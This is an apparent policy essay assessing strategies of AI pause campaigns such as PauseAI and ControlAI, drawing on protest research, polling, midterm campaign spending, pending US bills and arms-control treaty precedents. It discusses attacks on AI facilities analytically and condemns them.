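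Other incidents damaged only property. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others who vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) covered an attack with the same slogan that September. It is unclear who was responsible in either city. Mila was an odd target, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

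It would be a mistake to group all illegal protest with these attacks, since a sit-in may break the law without anyone getting hurt. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before the authorities removed them, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

Threats are much more common than attacks. A CNN investigation, summarised in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, found that police in dozens of American communities had responded more than 100 times in a year to threats connected with data centres. Almost none led to violence. According to Exame, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts both April attacks as terrorism under its own definition, but it found neither a link between the attackers nor a coordinated campaign.

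Narrow and broad movements both face this problem. The Indianapolis note was about data centres, whereas Moreno-Gama had published an essay warning of human extinction. Fear of extinction carries a special hazard, because someone who expects everybody to die may conclude that any means of preventing it is justified. That conclusion does not follow even if the fear is correct, because killing one company head would leave every other developer free to carry on and would probably make politicians less willing to listen.

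### Do militants help or harm the moderates?

Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's militant wing does to its moderate wing. Militants might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might make the whole movement look dangerous.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants in an experiment read the same description of a moderate group, but the aims and tactics of a second group in the same movement varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical,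 identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

A British study looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a climate group, stopped traffic on several days by climbing the gantries above the M25, the motorway that circles London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to about 53 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

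Three percentage points is a net gain of around forty people in the sample. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time. Anyone who followed climate news closely that month would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons. The experiments avoid this weakness, but their participants read about a group on a screen, which is not much like being stuck in traffic it has stopped. Simpson is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

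These results are also hard to apply to AI because moderates can gain from the contrast only if the public can tell them apart from the militants. The experimenters told participants which group was which, and Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. PauseAI is a few years old, and many people who hear of it will also be hearing of Stop AI for the first time. Just Stop Oil's tactic, blocking a road, was also far less extreme than firebombing somebody's home. At most, these studies suggest that Stop AI's blockades may do PauseAI less harm than one might fear.

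### Violence by strangers

A movement that works in many countries can be harmed by a violent attack in any one of them, even if the attacker has no connection to it. A small risk in each country can therefore add up to a large risk for the whole movement. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a 5 per cent chance per year of an attack that the press connects with the movement. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack across 17 countries is 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58 per cent in a year, and over 80 per cent in two years.

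News of that attack will spread to other countries. A politician in Paris deciding whether to meet the French chapter can read about a firebomb in San Francisco, and the movement's opponents can bring it up without proving any connection. The authorities may also watch peaceful groups more closely. In April 2026 officials in Colorado warned police that extreme anti-technology ideas were attracting anarchists, radical environmentalists and white supremacists, ynet reports.

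PauseAI's main protection is a code of conduct that every member signs. Da Rui and Fournes also promise that PauseAI will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence and will not ally with them. They think the damage from an association with violence can be reversed if the organisation acts fast, but is "catastrophic if not".

A code of this kind gives moderators a rule to enforce and lets the organisation point to a standard it set before anything went wrong. Public dissociation also helps people see moderates and militants as different groups, which the contrast effect requires. But a code binds only the people who accept it, and anyone can open a chat account. Expelling someone can also make matters worse if it cuts him off from the people most likely to notice that he is becoming dangerous. In Kirchner's case, Stop AI did notice, and raised the alarm after expelling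 him.

The attack on Altman's home was the first serious test of PauseAI's approach. PauseAI condemned it promptly, as did the Future of Life Institute. A few months later volunteers were signing up in record numbers, so the attack evidently did not deter recruits for long. Its effect on legislators is harder to know, because politicians who drop a meeting seldom explain why.

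## Turning public concern into pressure on one's own government

Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support so that she could act on it. They base their strategy on cases like hers. An expert may convince a legislator in one good meeting, but acting on the issue would use up her political capital and annoy an industry that her government is trying to attract. If no voters write to her about it, she returns to the subjects they do write about.

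Before a private worry can change a vote in parliament, people have to form an opinion, care about the issue more than about most others, and organise. Politicians then have to notice these people and decide to act on their wishes. Bricmont's remark suggests that the middle steps are missing. It is weaker evidence that she would act if campaigners supplied them, because asking activists for more public support is also a polite way to refuse.

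### What people tell pollsters

Public opinion is the easiest step. In September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, several pollsters asked directly about slowing or stopping AI.

| Poll | People questioned | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
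| Public First for Politico | 2,064 US adults | Pause, because AI is good enough now, or continue for further benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Public First for Politico | Over 2,000 adults in each of five other countries | The same | From 45% (Germany) to 51% (Britain) for a pause |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
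| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 US adults | How fast AI should develop | Slow down; very few want a complete stop |

The highest figure comes from Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, which asked about a bill by two progressive politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Even so, 63 per cent of Republican voters supported the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The poll came out one day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can hardly explain the results.

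Only 48 per cent of Americans chose a pause in Politico's poll, which set the risks of further development against its "significant benefits", according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Respondents to the other poll could support the bill without hearing about the drawbacks of a pause. Politico's respondents were also much more likely to be undecided, with 22 per cent saying they did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Among people who picked a side, support was 61 per cent in Politico's poll and 73 per cent in the other. Undecided people therefore account for some of the gap, and the wording probably accounts for much of the rest.

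Answers about foreign competition depend even more on how the question is worded. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China does. Yet in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and only 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the world (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Many people evidently want both, but Ipsos made them choose. Trump's voters are the least willing to give up the lead. The Ukrainian site Irtafax reports that nearly half of them told Politico's pollsters the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

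Europeans are also cautious about AI, but they do not necessarily want a ban. In an earlier YouGov survey, majorities of 55 to 73 per cent in seven EU countries put effective regulation ahead of encouraging AI development. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* sums up a nine-country survey as a demand for "rules, not bans". None of these polls covered China.

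About half of the public in several rich democracies would probably choose a pause over continued development, and a larger share would probably accept one if somebody else proposed it. That is a lot of support for a demand that BCS dismissed as unrealistic in 2023.

### How much they care

Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with others. Someone can want a pause in frontier AI development and still vote for a representative based on petrol prices.

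The figures seem to conflict on how much AI and data centres matter to people. GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. In an NBC exit poll at the American midterm elections on 3 November, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a "major" factor. But the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Voters in Wisconsin ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

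These results are compatible because a voter asked about each issue separately can call ten of them major but can rank only one first. The exit poll is also better evidence of voters' views on electricity bills than of their views on superintelligence.

Americans worry less about extinction than about nearer dangers. In October, 33 per cent saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 65 per cent saw a high risk of widespread job losses and 73 per cent a high risk of hacking (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high.

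Campaigners could succeed even if AI is a low priority for most voters, provided they had supporters in closely contested seats. A legislator who won by 51 per cent to 49 would lose if slightly more than 1 per cent of the voters switched to her opponent. A few thousand people who would change their vote over AI could therefore matter more to her than a large majority who would not, but only if she knows they exist.

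### Signals that politicians can read

A movement can send each of Charles Tilly's four signals in ordinary ways. Clergy or parents with children make a march look worthy, shared banners show unity, and standing for hours in the rain shows commitment. A movement can show its numbers through signatures or letters as well as marchers.

Da Rui and Fournes apply this scheme to emails as well as marches. A legislator who receives a thousand clumsy messages learns little from their arguments, but she sees that a thousand voters took the trouble to write. PauseAI then sends its more experienced volunteers to meet her and show the campaign's worthiness.

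Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Tilly's idea on politicians in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited so that the protesters appeared more or less worthy, united, numerous and committed. The politicians then said how important the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. Size and unity changed their answers most. Politicians' existing views also mattered a great deal, but Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that a strong protest moved only those who already sympathised.

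This is encouraging for protesters in general but awkward for the pause campaigns, which have few supporters and would find it harder to stay united if they formed the broad alliances that could bring in more. The experiment also measured only what politicians said after watching a short clip. Promising to raise an issue is much easier than voting against one's party, and lobbyists have months to talk a politician out of it.

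Large protests tend to happen where people already agree with the protesters, so a favorable election result afterwards may not show that the protest changed how anyone voted. Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rainfall to address this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. Rain kept people at home in some places but not others. Because the rain was unrelated to local politics, Madestam and colleagues could compare otherwise similar places where rallies were larger or smaller by chance.

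The places that stayed dry later had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one additional vote. Members of Congress whose districts had larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

This is some of the best evidence that a protest can cause political change, but the numbers shouldn't be applied to AI campaigns, because the Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people in one day, had sympathetic television coverage, and could work through one of the two main parties. The finding that rallies left stronger local groups behind is more useful to PauseAI, which hopes its own marches will do the same.

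### Why 3.5 per cent is the wrong target

Activists often repeat that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who used data collected with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. No campaign in the data had failed if its active participation reached that share of the population at its peak. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth identified two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and warned readers to treat the figure as a rule of thumb.

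The 3.5 per cent figure, which in Britain would mean about 2.4 million people, or roughly 8,000 times the crowd at the London march in February 2026, does not apply to campaigns against frontier AI. The campaigns in the data aimed to topple a government, end an occupation or win independence. When millions of people stop cooperating with a ruler, soldiers and officials may desert him, leaving him unable to govern. PauseAI, by contrast, wants governments to stay in office and regulate companies.

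Protests by 3.5 per cent of the population are neither necessary nor sufficient to change a policy. Parliaments pass many laws that nobody has marched for. And after about a million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, Britain still joined the invasion a month later. That was under 2 per cent of the population, but the government probably would not have given way at 3.5 per cent either.

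### ControlAI's plan for a ban

ControlAI starts with legislators rather than the public. In 2025, with fewer than 15 staff, it got over 110 British legislators to support its statement on extinction risk. About half of those it briefed agreed to sign. In Canada, a single employee with no policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings followed. In the United States, with roughly one person working for five months, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and the staff of over 90 congressional offices.

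The group thinks it could win an international prohibition on superintelligence by doing the same on a larger scale. It puts its chances at about 10 per cent with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30 per cent with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, who could in principle meet every member within three to six months, and about six more to work on state legislators. It would also pay for $16 million of advertising, enough for around two billion views in the United States. ControlAI would also extend its British operation to the other G7 countries and the EU.

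These probabilities are guesses, and one critic of the plan reasonably asked what forecasting record supported them. The briefings did happen, but a legislator risks very little by signing a statement, so a high rate of signatures is weak evidence of how many would vote for a ban that their government opposed.

ControlAI and PauseAI also disagree about what is missing. ControlAI believes that most politicians have never heard the case for extinction risk in plain words, and that this lack of awareness is the main bottleneck. Bricmont had heard the case and agreed with it, but still wanted more public support. If she is typical, 18 skilled advocates could brief all of Congress and persuade many members privately, but those members would still want more public support.

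The plan does include some pressure from voters. ControlAI has about 180,000 email subscribers, and around 2 per cent of them, or 3,600 people, act when it asks them to contact their representatives. With the two million supporters it hopes to recruit in a year, the same rate would yield 40,000 people per appeal, or about 90 for each district of the House of Representatives if they all lived in the United States and were spread evenly. A congressional office would probably notice 90 messages, but they might not make the member worry about re-election.

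Another criticism is that the briefings could backfire. Some readers of the plan argued that warnings about powerful AI had already inspired entrepreneurs to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments might likewise respond by trying to build it first. ControlAI answers that starting companies is simply what entrepreneurs do, whereas decisions in democratic governments involve many people, which should favour caution. This is plausible for a parliament but less reassuring for a president or a defence ministry, and the history of nuclear weapons does not obviously support it.

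### What the midterm money bought

ControlAI expects less opposition than most campaigns face, because almost nobody wants to die. The American midterms tested that expectation, and organised opposition appeared long before a ban was close.

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules. Its donors included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules. Public First's political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The group is unrelated to the London polling firm of the same name that worked for Politico.

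NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two of its races still uncalled at the time. Its win rate was higher partly because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

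Individual races are more informative, though their results are mixed. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, even though Public First had spent $15 million on his side. In South Carolina, two industry-backed committees spent a combined $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a heavily Republican state (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). In Florida, the industry's network helped elect a governor who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

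Campaign money worked best early, in races that drew little attention. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two biggest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, where few people vote. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By the general election, many Democrats were campaigning against the technology companies and winning (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

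Politicians clearly noticed voters' hostility to the industry. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, although the economy and Donald Trump's record had a lot to do with that. The results were not a victory for a pause, because Public First's candidates campaigned for oversight and its largest known donor builds frontier AI. William Lawrence, a new Democratic member from Michigan, did call for a pause on developing AI models, but he also campaigned hard against data centres, and it is impossible to say which position won him votes.

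The pause groups could not have competed on spending in any case. Leading the Future spent over 13 times as much on defeating Bores as PauseAI had spent on everything in three years. But employee opposition gave the pause groups a source of influence that money could not match. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give.

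Companies can also put pressure on advocacy groups through the courts. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents) to nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven that October. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered the papers to his home and OpenAI wanted his private messages about the law. OpenAI replied that it was trying to find out whether Musk was secretly funding its critics.

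It is legitimate to ask that in a lawsuit, but messages to legislators about a bill have little to do with it. Even a weak subpoena makes a small organisation pay for lawyers and takes time away from campaigning. California passed the law anyway. The tactic would do more damage to a group like PauseAI, whose volunteers have no legal department and may not want strangers reading their messages.

### Passing a law is not the same as stopping a training run

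Even if campaigners get politicians to act, the effect depends on what the politicians decide. As of early December 2026, most of the proposed American measures would have left companies free to train more powerful systems.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Would it halt frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed by company heads in September 2026 | Voluntary internal and external audits | No |
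| California's safety law | Passed in 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is the kind of law that public pressure might plausibly produce soon. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it, and it covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 elementary calculations. The original text would have barred states from adding obligations in the same areas. Two weeks after the midterms, one of its sponsors published a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This was a defeat for the industry's lobbyists. But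 the Act would still allow a company that disclosed its risks and submitted to the required audits to train a model a hundred times larger.

Such laws may still help. Auditors could discover a danger that persuades politicians to go further, and a pause would be easier to enforce if regulators already knew who was training which models. But the laws could also reassure the public enough to weaken the pressure on politicians, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

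The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders–Casar bill, comes much closer to the movement's demands. It would pause advanced AI until a new federal department had set up safety rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the then-Republican Congress.

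The new Congress is friendlier to AI regulation, but supporters may still lack the votes to pass it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to vote with every Democrat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain for the same reason, and the bills it discusses are much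 milder.

If two-thirds of Congress voted for the ban, superintelligence would be illegal in the United States. For the rest of the world, the bill instructs the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls.

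## Treaties won by campaigners and smaller states without the great powers

The Sanders–Casar bill would begin with a ban in the United States and leave the rest of the world for later. Campaigners who expect to lose in Washington could first seek a ban among smaller states, then use it to press the governments that had refused. Campaigners against landmines did something like this in the 1990s, and more than 160 states later joined a treaty that the United States, Russia and China never signed.

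### The boomerang pattern

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described one version of this method, which they called the boomerang pattern, in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* sets out its steps. Activists ask their own government to change a policy, and it refuses. They then turn to organisations abroad, which persuade foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on the activists' government.

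Argentina under military rule is a standard example. After the coup of 1976, families of people the regime had abducted got no answers at home, so they and local human rights groups sent evidence abroad. The United States cut military aid. In 1978 it held up export finance that the generals wanted until they agreed to admit investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

The last step worked because the generals needed something from Washington. An American campaigner who wants to use the boomerang against the White House would need a foreign government with comparable leverage over the United States, and few have it. A Chinese campaigner would also have trouble with the earlier steps, since working with foreign organisations against government policy is dangerous in China.

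### How a ban spreads

Governments may also adopt a ban because others have. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, studied how states come to accept norms, which they define as standards of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor. At first, campaigners have to persuade governments one at a time. Once enough governments have accepted the norm, others copy them quickly because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. Eventually people stop debating the norm, as has largely happened with women's right to vote.

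Votes for women spread in this way. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country did so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so with no domestic pressure at all. If the same pattern held for AI, it would help PauseAI greatly, because the group has no organised presence in most of the world and would need strong movements only in the countries that went first.

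Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that states rarely start copying a norm rapidly before a third of all states have adopted it, which today would mean about 65. They call a state critical if the norm's purpose would be compromised without it, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. The United States and China are critical to a ban on frontier AI. But rapid copying can start without all the critical states, as it did with landmines.

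The one-third figure comes from past successes, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why the tipping point falls there. Many norms never reach it. A campaign that signs up 65 states has met a condition that successful campaigns usually met, but that is far from guaranteeing success.

The table compares three campaigns that tried to get a ban in this way.

| Campaign | Began | Treaty | States that joined | Main absentees |
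|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1992 | Signed in 1997 | More than 160, of which five have left | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Nuclear weapons | 2007 | Adopted in 2017 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | None yet | None | United States and Russia oppose binding rules |

### Landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 1996 the members agreed only to modest limits. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the convention and to sign it in Ottawa fourteen months later.

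By May 1997 about 60 states supported the ban. Britain and France, which both produced mines, joined them in the middle of the year, and more than 120 states signed in December. This closely fits the theory of a tipping point, as expected, since Finnemore and Sikkink used the case to illustrate the theory.

The treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade antipersonnel mines. More than 50 countries once produced these mines, but by the mid-2020s the campaign's own monitors listed only about a dozen. Open trade between governments almost ceased. Even the United States, which never joined, has not used antipersonnel mines on a significant scale since the 1991 Gulf War. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that American officials felt they had to explain why they still needed mines in Korea, which they probably would not have done if nobody disapproved.

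It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty opened for signature. Campaigners can fairly claim that the stigma against these mines came before the treaty and drove the change from the start. But the mines were also much easier to give up because armies had substitutes that could do most of the same job, such as anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, both of which the treaty allows.

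The stigma has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian forces have laid enormous numbers of mines there. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw, and all five had left by the end of February 2026.

Only five of more than 160 members have left the treaty, but all five border Russia and left because they thought they might need the mines. Dozens of other members have never expected a land invasion, so their staying in the treaty is little evidence of whether the ban can hold under pressure. Finland and Poland had become full members only in 2012, when war with Russia seemed remote. A state may sincerely give up a weapon it thinks it doesn't need, then change its mind when a rival becomes more threatening.

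### Nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in 2007. Its organisers hoped that states without nuclear weapons would outlaw them, and that the resulting stigma would put pressure on the nuclear powers, which they did not expect to join a ban at the start. Non-nuclear states adopted a treaty at the United Nations in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else to do so.

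Reed's *Seismic Impact* (2024) counts the nuclear ban treaty among the disarmament movement's achievements, but acknowledges that no nuclear-armed state or NATO member had signed it or changed its policies. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the total to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. It would be unfair to blame the ban for these setbacks, but it has not prevented them.

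This campaign also fits poorly with the theory of tipping points. With 75 members, the treaty has the support of 39 per cent of the UN's 193 states, which is more than a third. Yet it had 73 members in February 2025 and gained only two more in the next 21 months. One explanation is that the states that have not joined are all critical ones. Another is that many of them rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and would have to give up that protection to join.

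ICAN and its partners have also tried to make nuclear weapons harder to finance. The treaty does not mention banks, but campaigners argue that lending to a company that makes warheads counts as helping with a forbidden activity. In January 2018 ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for public employees, said it would sell its shares in such companies, citing changes in society and internationally. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund began excluding makers of nuclear weapons more than a decade before the treaty.

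Even if the treaty persuaded some investors to divest, it is unclear whether this affected the manufacturers. When one fund sells its shares, another investor buys them. The companies' income comes from government contracts, and a government that wants missiles can pay a little more for them if the companies' borrowing costs rise. There is no good evidence that divestment has slowed a nuclear weapons programme.

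The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The members agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of financial help, but put off a planned international trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land. They also called on the nuclear powers to keep humans in control of their weapons as AI enters command systems.

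Melissa Parke of ICAN argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and a French law extending compensation to test victims passed the same week. Given the timing, embarrassment may well have played a part. But a country can compensate the victims of past tests and still keep every warhead, so this is evidence of influence on a question where the nuclear powers had much less to lose.

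### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. It wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. These weapons choose and attack targets without a human approving the strike. A remotely piloted drone does not count if a person still decides whom to hit (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in the same consensus forum that failed to ban landmines.

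The campaigners had high hopes for the forum's review conference in November 2026. A group of government experts had just agreed on possible elements of a set of rules, and a month earlier 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a year of negotiations on a binding agreement and complained that a few states had used the consensus rule to block progress.

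Most countries at the UN conference on autonomous weapons favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the talks ended without a treaty, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text uses "develop" instead. Experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026 (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

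If all goes well, governments will have a text to consider in late 2028, more than fifteen years after the campaign began. The majority could instead leave the talks and write its own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did. That would produce a treaty sooner, but without the United States, Russia and perhaps most of the other states building the weapons.

### When stigma works

Three features of landmines probably helped the first of these campaigns achieve so much more than the others. Armies could mostly do without landmines, anybody could see what they did, and many producers depended on foreign buyers who might stop buying.

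| Technology | Can its owners do without it? | Can outsiders see its use? | Do foreign buyers matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Mostly, until an invasion threatens | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Their owners think not | Yes, if one explodes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Less and less | Often not | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Companies and leading governments think not | The products, yes; the training, hardly | Yes |

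This explanation rests on only three campaigns, and it is easy to find a pattern in so few after the event. It also leaves out other possible factors. Finnemore and Sikkink mention research by Richard Price, who argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that associating them with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped get them banned. The conditions are still a reasonable place to start with AI.

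Frontier AI does badly on the first condition. American politicians often describe leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and most Americans want the country to develop it faster than China does. Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute. A general without mines can slow an advancing army in other ways, but a government that believes superintelligence would decide the next war will not think ordinary software is nearly as good.

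Campaigners for a narrow prohibition can reasonably reply that nobody depends on superintelligence yet, because it does not exist. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people before armies had come to rely on them, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. But blinding lasers were a minor weapon, whereas several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. The precedent shows that states can ban a weapon in advance, but they may still refuse to ban one they expect to be decisive.

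The harm from frontier AI is also harder to show. Campaigners against landmines made powerful use of photographs of people who had lost legs. Keck and Sikkink argued that campaigns travel well across cultures when innocent people suffer bodily harm and a short chain of events connects the cause to the injury. Human extinction would be bodily harm, but the chain from a training run in a data centre to everybody's death is long and disputed, and nobody can photograph the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened. Meanwhile, millions of people use the AI companies' products every day and find them helpful.

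It can be hard to tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously, even when people have died, because the same drone may have a human choosing its targets one day and software choosing them the next. A News notes that public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack. A forbidden AI training run could similarly look much like a permitted one from outside the building.

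Frontier AI fits the third condition better. Developers sell their models worldwide and, unlike warhead manufacturers, need many customers. If smaller states have a way to restrain developers, it probably starts with that need for customers.

### The red lines call

At the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, campaigners presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French Center for AI Safety started it with two other nonprofits, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and several former heads of state or government. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement.

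The organisers offered examples of red lines but left the choice to diplomats and scientists. Some examples concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation.

Leaving the lines open made it easier for people to sign, but clear and specific norms spread more easily, according to some of the research that Finnemore and Sikkink review. "No antipersonnel mines" is easy to understand, while a rule against unauthorised self-improvement would need a lot of explanation. Developers already use AI to write code and evaluate new models, as one reader of the organisers' announcement pointed out, so it is unclear where the line would fall. A company could also satisfy the wording by having a manager authorise the work.

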